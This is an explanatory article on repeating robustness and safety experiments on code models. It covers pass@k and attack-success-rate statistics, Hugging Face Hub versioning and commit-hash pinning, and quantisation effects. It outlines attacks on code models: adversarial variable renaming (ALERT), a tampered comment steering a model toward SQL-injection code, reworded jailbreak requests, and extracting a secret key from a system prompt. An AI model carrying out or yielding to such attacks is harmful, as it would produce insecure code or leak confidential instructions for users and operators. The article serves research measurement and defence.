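# Reproducing safety and robustness studies of code models: open weights on the Hugging Face Hub and proprietary APIs

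## What does it take to repeat a robustness experiment on a code model?

A code model is a language model for writing, completing, translating or analysing program code. Programmers use code models as autocomplete in an editor, as chat assistants and, increasingly, as agents that work through a whole software project on their own. A code model can answer a request correctly but fail on another version with the same meaning, and someone who wants a wrong answer can search for wording that produces one. Robustness is how well a model's behaviour holds up when its input changes, whether by accident or on purpose. Researchers measure it by altering a set of inputs and counting how many outputs get worse.

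A robustness result is more valuable if a second team can repeat the experiment and get the same figure. To do that, the team needs the same model, and not every developer releases its model's weights.

### Weights and access

A code model is a neural network, a chain of layers that each do arithmetic on the output of the one before. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, write this chain as a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. The architecture determines the form of the arithmetic and the weights determine the rest, so anyone with both has the complete model.

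Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, because its developer publishes the weights. Most people get them from the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public site for sharing model weights and datasets, where a hash identifies each saved version of a model. The developer of a proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, keeps the weights private, so users' programs send requests to the hosted model through an API and receive only the answers.

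"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though many people use the two as synonyms. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires developers to publish the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled outsider to build a close equivalent. Developers may withhold data they cannot share if they describe it completely.

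A robustness test runs on the finished model, so a second team can usually repeat it without the training data. But if that data included the test problems, the model may score well from memory. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 Python problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. They did so because their training code came from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. The problem set, HumanEval, later became a common basis for robustness tests.

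### Three kinds of experiment

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on code models into poisoning, which corrupts the training; privacy attacks, which extract confidential information; and evasion, which misleads a trained model through its input. The experiments below all change only the model's input.

The simplest robustness experiment on a code model uses edits that preserve a program's meaning. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early example, gave models half-written functions to complete. One function removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, which is named `s` in the code. The altered version renames this variable `lines`. A Python interpreter treats the two versions alike, so a model that completes one correctly ought to complete the other. Unit tests check this by calling the completed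 function with known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

ReCode has over 30 types of edit meant to preserve a problem's meaning. They change names, layout, syntax and the plain-English description at the head of a function. On half-written HumanEval problems, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 54.9% before any syntax edits and 15.9% after them. The 15.9% is a worst case over several types of edit, each in five random versions, and a single renaming lowers the score less. Five annotators compared a sample of original and edited problems, and in 90% of the pairs a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved.

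Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, searched for variable names that would mislead a model instead of drawing names at random. In one of their examples, a model that labels C functions as vulnerable or safe changes its label when the variable `buffer` is renamed `queue`. Their method, ALERT, uses a language model to propose plausible new names, tries them one by one, and keeps whichever most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. If that fails, a genetic algorithm searches combinations of names. A team can save ReCode's altered prompts in a file and share them, but ALERT finds its altered programs by searching against one particular model, so repeating the experiment on a new model requires a new search.

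The problem persists in some later models more than in others. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested how well 14 models, 11 of them open-weight, predict what short Python functions return. Renaming the variables lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a flagship model from December 2025, from 99.24% to 75.75%, but lowered that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro only from 99.24% to 98.37%. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) rewrote whole repositories and had agents fix bugs in them. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and significantly in 6 of 16 set-ups. The study chose its edits at random, so an attacker who picked the worst variants could do more harm.

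Other experiments use inputs that lead a model to write wrong or insecure code. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that looks up a customer by name, in a file where somebody has tampered with a comment. The model then writes code that inserts the name directly into the database query, so a visitor can run a database command by typing it into the name field. This flaw is called SQL injection. Researchers measure the share of completions that contain it. Ordinary unit tests miss it because the function still returns the right customer for every ordinary name. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem et al., 2025) lists SQL injection among the aims of such an attacker, but its research questions concern functional correctness, which changes to single words harmed more than changes to whole sentences.

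Other experiments test jailbreaking, the use of prompts that try to make a model break its instructions. For example, a company might tell its coding assistant to refuse requests for malicious software. Testers take a fixed list of requests that the assistant refuses, reword each one, and count how many it then fulfils. A judge has to decide whether each reply fulfils the request, because a unit test can't. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model.

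### From answers to scores

For code that unit tests can check, the usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers generate n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c samples that pass every test, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

which they then average over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples in which every sample is wrong. With 10 samples of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. A tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of a single sample and compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives 83.2%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased (on average it comes out too low) and that the formula above is not.

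A pass@k score is hard to interpret without the settings used to produce it. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next token is, also affects the score. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The number of samples drawn per problem can differ even within one study. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), StarCoder's developers drew 200 samples per problem from open models and 20 from models behind an API. Both sample sizes give an unbiased estimate of pass@1, but the estimate from 20 is noisier, and 20 samples are too few to compute pass@100.

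To express the harm that an edit does, ReCode uses the relative drop:

relative drop = (pass@k before − pass@k after) / pass@k before.

ReCode makes s random versions of each edit, usually five, and counts a problem as solved in the "after" score only if the model solves all of them. A larger s therefore yields a larger drop from the same model. Relative and absolute drops can also rank models differently. In the renaming test of Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost 23.5 points and the open-weight Qwen2.5 14B lost 6.5. But Qwen started at 22.5%, so its relative drop was larger, at 29% against 24% for GPT-5.2.

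Attacks have their own score, the attack success rate (ASR): the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. If that share is p in n attempts (n now counts attempts, not samples per problem), an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals of this type, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if an attack fails 30 times out of 30, the formula gives a success rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, even though 30 failures don't prove that the attack never works.

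An ASR also depends on what counts as an attempt. Yang and colleagues counted only programs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, and ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT on 53.62% of these in vulnerability prediction. CodeBERT had classified only 63.76% of the test programs correctly, so ALERT succeeded on at most 34% of the full test set. In jailbreaking, the most common mistake is to overlook the number of tries. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of ASRs compare unlike quantities in this way, or rely on judges that do not measure what the study claims to measure.

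### A worked example

Suppose a team gives a model the 164 HumanEval problems, each with half a solution already written, and collects one answer per problem. The model solves 100. The team then renames the variables in the half-solutions, changes nothing else, and asks again. Of the 100 problems it solved before, the model now solves 80.

Pass@1 before the renaming is 100/164, or 61.0%. If the model still fails the other 64 problems, pass@1 afterwards is 80/164, or 48.8%, a drop of 12.2 points, or 20% in relative terms. Treated as an attack on the 100 solved problems, the renaming has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, with an approximate interval from 12% to 28%.

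But suppose the new names help the model solve 15 of the other 64 problems. Pass@1 after the edit is then 95/164, or 57.9%, and the relative drop shrinks to 5%, although the same 20 answers have broken. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of models that write checks for hardware designs, reports this effect. Renaming lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's overall accuracy by only 1.0 point but broke 10.2% of the answers that had been right. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose by 9.8 points, even though 19.5% of its right answers broke. A second team that knows only the headline figure cannot tell which of these quantities it should try to reproduce.

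The interval of 12% to 28% describes how the rate might vary over other problems of the same sort, not how far the second team's result should differ from the first. Both teams use the same 164 problems, which removes that source of chance. If they also use greedy decoding, as ReCode did, the model always takes the most probable next token, and little chance should remain. If the second team then finds 26 broken answers instead of 20, something in the set-up has probably changed, even though its figure is inside the interval. Where the model samples at random, as agents generally do, both teams need repeated runs before they can draw that conclusion.

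### Reproduction, replication and a case in between

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, distinguishes between reproducing and replicating a result. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the same experimental set-up, which for computational work means "using the author's own artifacts". A different team replicates a result by obtaining it with artefacts "which they develop completely independently". ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artefact as any digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated, such as scripts, input data and raw results. ACM swapped the terms "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so badges issued up to 14 May of that year use them the other way round.

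In the worked example, a team attempts a reproduction if it runs the original renaming script on the original model, and a replication if it writes its own scoring code and its own renaming script from the paper's description.

Suppose a study tested a proprietary model that its developer has since changed. A team that reruns the original scripts is not replicating the study, because it has not built its artefacts independently. It is not reproducing the study either, because ACM's definition requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions, and the model, the most important part of that system, is different. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), which tried to repeat published studies that used OpenAI's models, concluded that its work fitted neither definition and used the two terms interchangeably.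 If the new figure differs from the old one, the cause may be an error in the original study or the change in the model, and rerunning the scripts alone cannot show which.

### What the second team needs

A second team needs six things to get the same figure, and to know why if it doesn't. With an open-weight model, the team can in principle have all six. With a proprietary model, the first stays on the developer's servers, as does part of the fourth if the defence includes the developer's own filters.

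- The exact model, which means the particular saved weights or, for a proprietary model, the dated version. For an agent it also means the scaffold, the software through which the model reads files and runs commands. Mahmud and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one scaffold and the most brittle in another.
- The generation settings: temperature, number of samples, the point at which output stops, and the full text of the prompt. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about runtime errors to their prompt, GPT-5.2 went from naming the right error in 15% of cases to 81%.
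- The attack code, with its parameters. "We renamed variables" is not enough. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of program-repair models, renaming local variables cut pass@10 by 50.5% to 57.31%, while renaming function parameters by the same method did much less. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare ALERT with an earlier attack whose paper gave no standard limit on the number of search steps. They had to settle on 100 themselves, after a trial on 5% of the test data for one task.
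- Any defence code. If the first team retrained the model on altered programs to harden it, a second team without the hardened weights or the retraining script can test only the undefended model.
- The data, in both original and altered form. A random edit produces different text on each run unless the authors publish the altered files or the seed of the random number generator. In the agent study, the model under test also picked out the keywords that some of the edits used, so even the inputs depended in part on the model.
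- The scoring code, including unit tests, time limits, the rule for finding the answer in a longer reply and, for jailbreaks, the judge. Spiess and colleagues accepted a reply with several answers if any one of them was right. A stricter rule would give lower scores from identical output.

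## What does the Hub keep fixed, and for how long?

Once a team downloads an open-weight model, nobody else can change its copy. A second team usually starts from the model's name in a paper, and by then the files under that name may have changed or disappeared. The Hub keeps old versions of a model, and each version's hash identifies the exact contents of its files. Whether an old version is still available years later depends mostly on the account that uploaded it.

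### How the Hub stores a model

The Hub keeps each model in its own repository, a folder that records its past states using Git, the version-control system most programmers use for source code. When an owner changes files and saves the result, Git records a commit, which Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* compares to a "revision" of the project. Anyone can open the history of a public repository and see what each commit changed.

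A typical language-model repository contains:

- Weight files. A large model's weights usually fill several files, and an index lists which numbers are in which file.
- Configuration files. One describes the architecture, such as the number of layers. Another often sets defaults for generation, including the temperature.
- Tokeniser files, which determine how the software cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads. They often include a chat template, the pattern of markers that the software puts around a user's message.
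- The model card, a README file in which the owner describes the model. A card is optional.

Changes to the configuration or the tokeniser can alter a model's output even if the weights stay the same. If an owner corrects the chat template, for example, the same prompt reaches the model as a different sequence of tokens, and a jailbreak that relied on the old sequence may stop working. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) shows part of the commit history of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which includes updates to both the tokeniser and the configuration.

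Copying a Git repository normally fetches every past version of every file, which for a language model could mean hundreds of gigabytes of unneeded data. The Hub therefore keeps large files in separate storage and puts a small pointer file in the Git repository instead, as Hugging Face's *Xet* explains. The storage system, also called Xet, has replaced the older Git LFS. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer records the large file's size and its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character string. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

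Git then computes a 40-character hash for the commit, which depends on every file in the repository at that moment, including the pointers. Because the pointer contains the hash of the weights, the commit hash also identifies the exact weights, even though they are stored outside Git. The commit hash is the most precise identifier a model on the Hub can have.

Matching hashes prove that two teams have the same weights, but the weights can also be the same when the hashes differ, because changing any byte of a file changes its hash. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* shows, as an example, the history of one weight file of about 440 megabytes. A commit in April 2024 changed the file's hash but left its size exactly the same. According to the commit message, the change updated the names of some of the arrays inside the file. If that is accurate, the learned numbers did not change.

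### Downloading by name and by revision

Most research scripts fetch a model with one line of Python that names the account and repository, such as `Qwen/Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct`. Unless that line also specifies a revision, the software downloads the latest commit on the default branch, `main`. The same script can therefore fetch different files in March and September without warning.

To avoid this, a script can specify a `revision`. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* lists the accepted values: a branch, a tag, a pull request (a proposed change) or a commit hash. A branch moves forward with every new commit, so naming one fixes very little. A tag is safer because it labels a particular commit, for example as `v1.0`. However, Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* shows that owners can delete and create tags, so they can later reuse the same label for another commit.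 Only the commit hash always refers to the same files. The script must give the full hash, because the download function does not accept the seven-character abbreviation that programmers often use.

A team that forgot to record the revision can sometimes recover it. The download function saves files in a local cache, and in Hugging Face's examples the file path includes the full commit hash. The hash stays there until somebody empties the cache or replaces the computer. After that, a team reproducing the study can only search the repository's history for the last commit before the experiment, if the paper gives the experiment's date.

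If a model depends on two repositories, researchers need to pin both. Researchers often publish a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of changes to a base model stored in another repository. A hardened code model might be published this way. The adapter's configuration names the base model, but unless someone has also pinned the base model's revision, the software combines the old adapter with whatever base weights are current.

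### Weight files and repositories that run code

Many older weight files, with endings such as `.bin` and `.pt`, use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can include function calls. An attacker can therefore write a weight file that runs a command on any computer that loads it.

Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions. The file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading the file only reads numbers into memory. The format was already dominant by March 2024. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models, and 86% of them listed safetensors as their format.

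Old pickle files can be harder to load than old safetensors files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, the PyTorch library has by default refused to load pickle files that call functions outside an approved list. This protects users, but a script from 2022 may fail to load its own authors' hardened model until someone turns the protection off and accepts the risk. Converting a pickle file to safetensors normally leaves the weights unchanged but changes the file's hash.

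Some repositories also contain Python code, which a model's owner can add if Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, does not yet support the model's architecture. Transformers downloads and runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs, so safetensors weights do not make such a repository safe.

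The owner can also change a result by changing the repository's code. For example, a new commit that corrects an arithmetic error in a layer can alter every output, even though the weight files stay the same. When the code is in the same repository as the weights, one commit hash covers both. But the configuration can also refer to code in another repository, which has its own history. The script then has to pin that code separately, using a second Transformers setting, `code_revision`.

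### New weights under an old name

In April 2024, Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a small language model that many researchers used because it runs on an ordinary graphics card. That summer, Microsoft trained the instruction-following versions on additional data and put the new weights in the same repositories, under the same names. According to Microsoft's model card, the update brought large gains in following instructions and producing structured output such as JSON. Both abilities affect scores on code tests, where a program has to find the answer in the model's reply.

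Two papers could thus both report results for `Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct` in 2024 but have tested different weights. Microsoft's updated model card includes the commit hash of the original release, so a team that knows which version a paper used can still download it.

Other owners are often less careful. Ajibode and colleagues examined the commit histories of 52,227 language models, taken from the Hub on 17 March 2024, whose base models they could identify. Only 3,471 (6.64%) had a version number in their names. The histories contained 524,419 changes to weight files, which the researchers count as potential versions, an average of 12 for each model with any such change.

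That comparison exaggerates the problem. The larger number is a count of file changes, so an update to a model whose weights fill ten files can count ten times. It also seems to include first uploads. Ajibode and colleagues' breakdown by format implies that about 42,000 models had a change to a safetensors file, while only about 45,000 had listed the format. It is unlikely that more than nine in ten owners later replaced their weights. Many of the other changes probably come from training scripts that upload a checkpoint, an intermediate state of the weights, every few hundred steps. The file extensions that the study counted also cover some files that hold no weights, such as the saved state of the training process.

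Even so, users can learn little about a model's version from its name on the Hub. Where owners did number versions, two thirds used whole numbers, such as v1 and v2, and the rest used finer ones, such as v1.1. In ordinary software, a new whole number means that something may stop working. Ajibode and colleagues sorted the changes between versions into nine categories and found no significant difference between whole-number and finer updates in any of them, so owners appear to choose the numbers more or less arbitrarily. Another third of all recorded changes, about 435,000, were to data and configuration files, which can also affect results.

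Tags could solve this, but few owners use them. Castaño and colleagues, who treated a tag as a release, counted about 1,200 releases and more than 200,000 commits in over 50,000 models. Owners more often open a new repository for each version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on the Hub in October 2026, and the last four digits appear to be the date, 17 October. A name like this helps readers of a paper, since the next release will presumably have a different one. The developer can still change files in the dated repository, so the commit hash is still necessary.

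### What an owner can remove

A commit hash identifies a set of files but does not guarantee that they will remain available. Owners can remove old files in several ways, with different effects on a team trying to reproduce a study.

| What the owner does | What happens to a download pinned to an old commit hash | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a new commit | It works as before | Yes |
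| Turns on access requests | It works only for accounts with access | Yes |
| Makes the repository private | It fails for everyone outside the owner's account or organisation | Yes |
| Deletes one large file from storage | It fails for that file | No |
| Squashes the history into one commit | It fails, because the old commit no longer exists | No |
| Deletes the repository | It fails | No |

Squashing, the least obvious of these, replaces the whole history with a single commit that contains the current files. A visitor sees the same model under the same name, but the older versions are gone, and Hugging Face warns that nobody can recover them. The squashed commit has a new hash, so a commit hash recorded in a paper no longer works, even if it pointed to the latest version before the squash. In that case the weights are still there, and a reader could confirm that the weight file is the same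 if the paper also gave its SHA-256 hash.

Owners can free storage by squashing, because old weight files count towards an account's total. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, so 50 full versions could take up 7 terabytes. In June 2026 free accounts had public storage on a "best-effort" basis, a paid personal account included up to 10 terabytes, and additional space cost $10 to $12 per terabyte a month. The same documentation recommends squashing to reclaim space, and also for repositories with thousands of commits, which make the site slow. A university group that has run out of space could easily delete the checkpoint used for a published table without realising that anyone needs it.

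Hugging Face also offers storage buckets, a newer service for files that change often. It keeps no past versions of these files, so buckets are a poor place to store a model that a paper refers to.

Whole models can disappear as well. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that it had missed a toxicity test the company required before release. Users who had already downloaded the weights uploaded copies under their own accounts, as the models' Apache 2.0 licence allowed. Hugging Face can also block downloads itself. In June 2022 it did this to GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a message board known for offensive content.

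According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, visitors to a private repository get the error "404 - Repo not found". A second team therefore can't tell from the message whether the repository has been deleted or is private, in which case they could ask the owner for access.

### Gated access and licences

An owner can also gate a repository, so that users must request access before downloading the files. Access is either granted automatically once the user agrees to share a username and email address with the owner, or requires the owner's approval. Ajibode and colleagues left out 1,497 gated models, including Llama 2, because requesting access to each one by hand was impractical.

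For a single reproduction, a gate usually causes a short delay. It matters more when a script has to run unattended, or when a reviewer wants to check an artefact anonymously and would have to give the authors an email address. An owner can also add a gate to a repository that has been open for years, which breaks scripts that access it without an account.

The licence determines what a second team may do with the files. Apache 2.0 lets anyone republish the weights, which is why the copies of WizardLM-2 were legal. Other licences limit commercial use or forbid certain applications, so a company might not be allowed to use the model to check a robustness claim about its own product. The Hub lets owners leave the licence field blank. Nobody then has clear permission to publish a copy, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. Any licence file is versioned with the rest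 of the repository, so a pinned revision also shows which terms came with those weights.

### Renamed and abandoned accounts

Owners can rename a repository or move it to an organisation, for example when a student's project becomes a laboratory's. The Hub normally redirects the old address to the new one, so old scripts keep working as long as nobody else takes the old name.

In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could register the name of a deleted Hub account and create repositories with the same names as the old ones. Any script that loaded one of those models by name would then download the stranger's files. Unit 42 demonstrated this with harmless replacements, which Google's and Microsoft's cloud services deployed from their own model catalogues.

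A commit hash protects against this kind of substitution. The stranger can copy the name and the README, but cannot produce different weights with the original hash, so a pinned download stops with an error. For a robustness study, an error is much better than unknowingly testing a replacement model, because the team might publish its different result as a failure to reproduce the original. Hashes also help if somebody breaks into the Hub itself, because a team with an old record of the hashes can check its files against them. Such an intrusion happened in July 2026, though it left no evidence of tampering with public models.

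### DOIs and copies elsewhere

A digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent reference, like those journals give to articles. Since October 2022, owners have been able to request one for a model on the Hub, and Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI* (2022) describes it as a link that "will never expire or change". Once a model has a DOI, its owner must ask Hugging Face's support staff to delete, rename or hide it, according to the company's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*.

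In practice, the lock prevents careless deletion, but a determined owner can still get a model removed. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Delete a repository with DOI*, a user who had created a DOI by accident could not remove the model, and support did not answer two emails. Staff solved the problem after the user contacted them through a chat service.

A DOI may not preserve the exact version that a paper used. Each DOI belongs to the revision that was current when the owner requested it, and after an update the owner can generate a new one, which makes the old one outdated. In another forum thread, *DOI Metadata and Findability*, a user complained that the Hub's DOIs gave no way to reach the content they were meant to identify. The user compared them with DOIs from Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN, which gives every version its own DOI plus one that always leads to the latest version.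 The list of locked actions also omits squashing the history and deleting single files, the two actions that destroy old versions while the repository stays up.

DataCite, which registers the Hub's DOIs, states in *DOI Persistence* that DOIs "cannot be deleted". This applies only to the identifier, because DataCite does not store the models. If Hugging Face grants a request to remove a model, its DOI will still exist but the weights will no longer be on the Hub.

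A copy outside the Hub is safer. Castaño and colleagues put their study's data and code on Zenodo, which has a standard limit of 50 gigabytes per record. That is enough for CodeBERT, most of the other small models in the older robustness papers, and many adapters. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each (14 gigabytes) also fits, but one with 70 billion does not. For larger models, the realistic options are a university's own storage, or a second Hub account if the licence permits it.

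Copies made by strangers are common but less reliable. On 28 October 2026, the first page of trending models on the Hub included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and three versions of it from other accounts. Judging by their names, two had been altered to refuse fewer requests, which would make them useless for repeating a jailbreaking test on the original. Some were also quantised, which means they store each weight in fewer bits, and this can change a model's behaviour. If the original repository disappears, a second team can trust a stranger's copy only if the team has the SHA-256 hashes of the original weight files and the hashes of the copied files match them.

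### Nvidia's planned purchase

Hugging Face sets all of these rules, and on 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts most of the world's publicly available open-weight models. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 of them on 28 October.

Nvidia's chief executive promised in the deal's announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), that the Hub would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". He also promised that developers would be free to choose their software, cloud provider and hardware, and would not need Nvidia's chips to build on the platform or deploy models through it.

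Regulators have not yet cleared Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and a way to hurt its rivals, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources and relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department declined to comment. Nvidia still expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that recent changes in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

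Huang's promises cover who may use the Hub and with what hardware. They help reproduction somewhat, because a second team that lacks Nvidia hardware or studies a competitor's model needs the same access as everyone else. They don't cover how long the Hub will keep old revisions, whether free storage will stay free, or whether models with DOIs will stay locked. Nvidia could keep every promise and still cap free public storage, which would give owners another reason to squash their histories.

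## Why can the same open weights give different results?

Two teams can download the same commit, give the model the same 164 problems and get different programs back. The commit hash fixes the files but not how each team runs them. One team may shrink the weights to fit its graphics card, wrap the prompt in different markers, or run the model on different software and hardware. Some of these choices change a few answers, and others can make a working model fail every problem.

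### Quantisation

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, even a model with 7 billion weights is too large for many graphics cards, so people often run a quantised copy with 2 to 8 bits per weight. Many such copies use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine (the software that loads weights and generates output). Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, uses llama.cpp.

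The usual GGUF methods divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale and a small whole-number code for every weight, and the engine multiplies the two to get an approximate weight back. For example, if a block's scale is 0.02, weights of 0.047 and 0.034 both get the code 2 and both come back as 0.04. Four bits allow 16 codes, but two bits allow only four, so the errors grow quickly at low bit counts. The quantising program searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error. It can also use an importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text, to make some errors count more than others.

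Quantising a model without an importance matrix can break it. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files of code-capable models from Ollama's official library. Seven of them solved at most 6 of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. Four of the seven were 2-bit and 3-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved none, although the library's 4-bit version solved 132. Patodiya got exactly the same results by quantising the original weights without an importance matrix, so the files were not corrupt. With a matrix and no other change, the 2-bit version solved 106 to 113 problems.

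A paper that tests "Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 2 bits" could therefore be about a model that writes gibberish or one that solves two thirds of HumanEval+. The method alone isn't enough to predict which, since the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B kept working at the same levels without a matrix.

Two GGUF files can differ even if they have the same label, such as Q4_K_M, which names a mixture of number types. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the Q4_K_M files from four repositories using the information on the model cards, and none of the rebuilt files matched the originals. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the number type of each array, 7 of 8 quantised files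 matched bit for bit. The compiler setting probably matters little for quality, because choosing the one that made builds agree across platforms worsened the model's prediction of text by only 0.06%. But a second team can't confirm that it has the same quantised file unless the paper gives that file's hash.

### The secret-key test

Quantised copies can also differ in how well they resist attacks. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in security research on language models. They put a secret key in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and told the model to keep it confidential. They then tried to extract the key with 16 types of attack, including jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes (strings of text added to the end of a request). An attack succeeded if the key appeared in the reply,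 so this test, unlike most jailbreaking tests, needs no human or model as judge.

The plan was 1,000 attempts for each configuration, spread evenly over the attack types, with system prompts drawn from 1,000 variants. The attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, were:

| Model and source of files | Unquantised | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 18.21 | 14.29 | 15.69 | 18.61 | 15.49 | 40.95 | 69.52 |
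| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 19.39 | 63.27 | 61.22 | 62.24 | 58.16 | 70.41 | 67.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 6.14 | 5.73 | 6.64 | 6.04 | 4.02 | 8.05 | 1.61 |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 11.22 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 25.51 | 29.59 | 17.35 | 13.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 21.18 | 10.04 | 11.35 | 18.37 | 16.87 | 22.59 | 32.33 |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable. The results for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 from Ollama fit that conclusion, but Ollama's Llama 2 leaked the key least often at 2 bits. A low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is more secure, since a badly damaged model may be unable to repeat the key.

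The largest gap is between the two sources of CodeLlama. At 8 bits, attacks succeeded 14.29% of the time on Ollama's file and 63.27% on TheBloke's, although the success rates for the unquantised versions were almost the same. TheBloke's figures probably come from fewer attempts than planned, because all seven in the CodeLlama row are multiples of 1/98, while Ollama's fit 994 attempts. Even with 98 attempts, the approximate 95% interval for TheBloke's 8-bit file is 54% to 73%, so chance does not explain the gap.

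The study describes Ollama and TheBloke as two inference engines, but TheBloke is a Hub account that publishes quantised copies of other developers' models. Ollama is both an engine and a library of model files. Switching between the two sources changed the model file and may also have changed the prompt template and the engine, so the test cannot show which change made CodeLlama leak.

Rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to explain the difference. When Patodiya quantised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to 8 bits, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11.55 at 16 bits to 11.60. CodeLlama is a different model, but it would be surprising if such a small change more than tripled its ASR.

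### Templates and system prompts

The chat template is a more likely cause. Some GGUF files don't include one, so the engine uses a generic pattern of markers that may never have appeared in the model's training data.

Patodiya found this in two of TheBloke's files for another code model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. In a short test of 15 problems per file, 28 of the 30 answers continued into invented turns of conversation. Switching to the right template, without changing the weights, raised the number of problems solved out of 164 from 16 to 98 for the 3-bit file and from 18 to 101 for the 4-bit file.

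If TheBloke's quantised CodeLlama files had the same defect, the model might not have recognised the order to keep the key secret as a system prompt. This could explain the different results only if the unquantised copy had a working template. Evertz and colleagues did not vary the template separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

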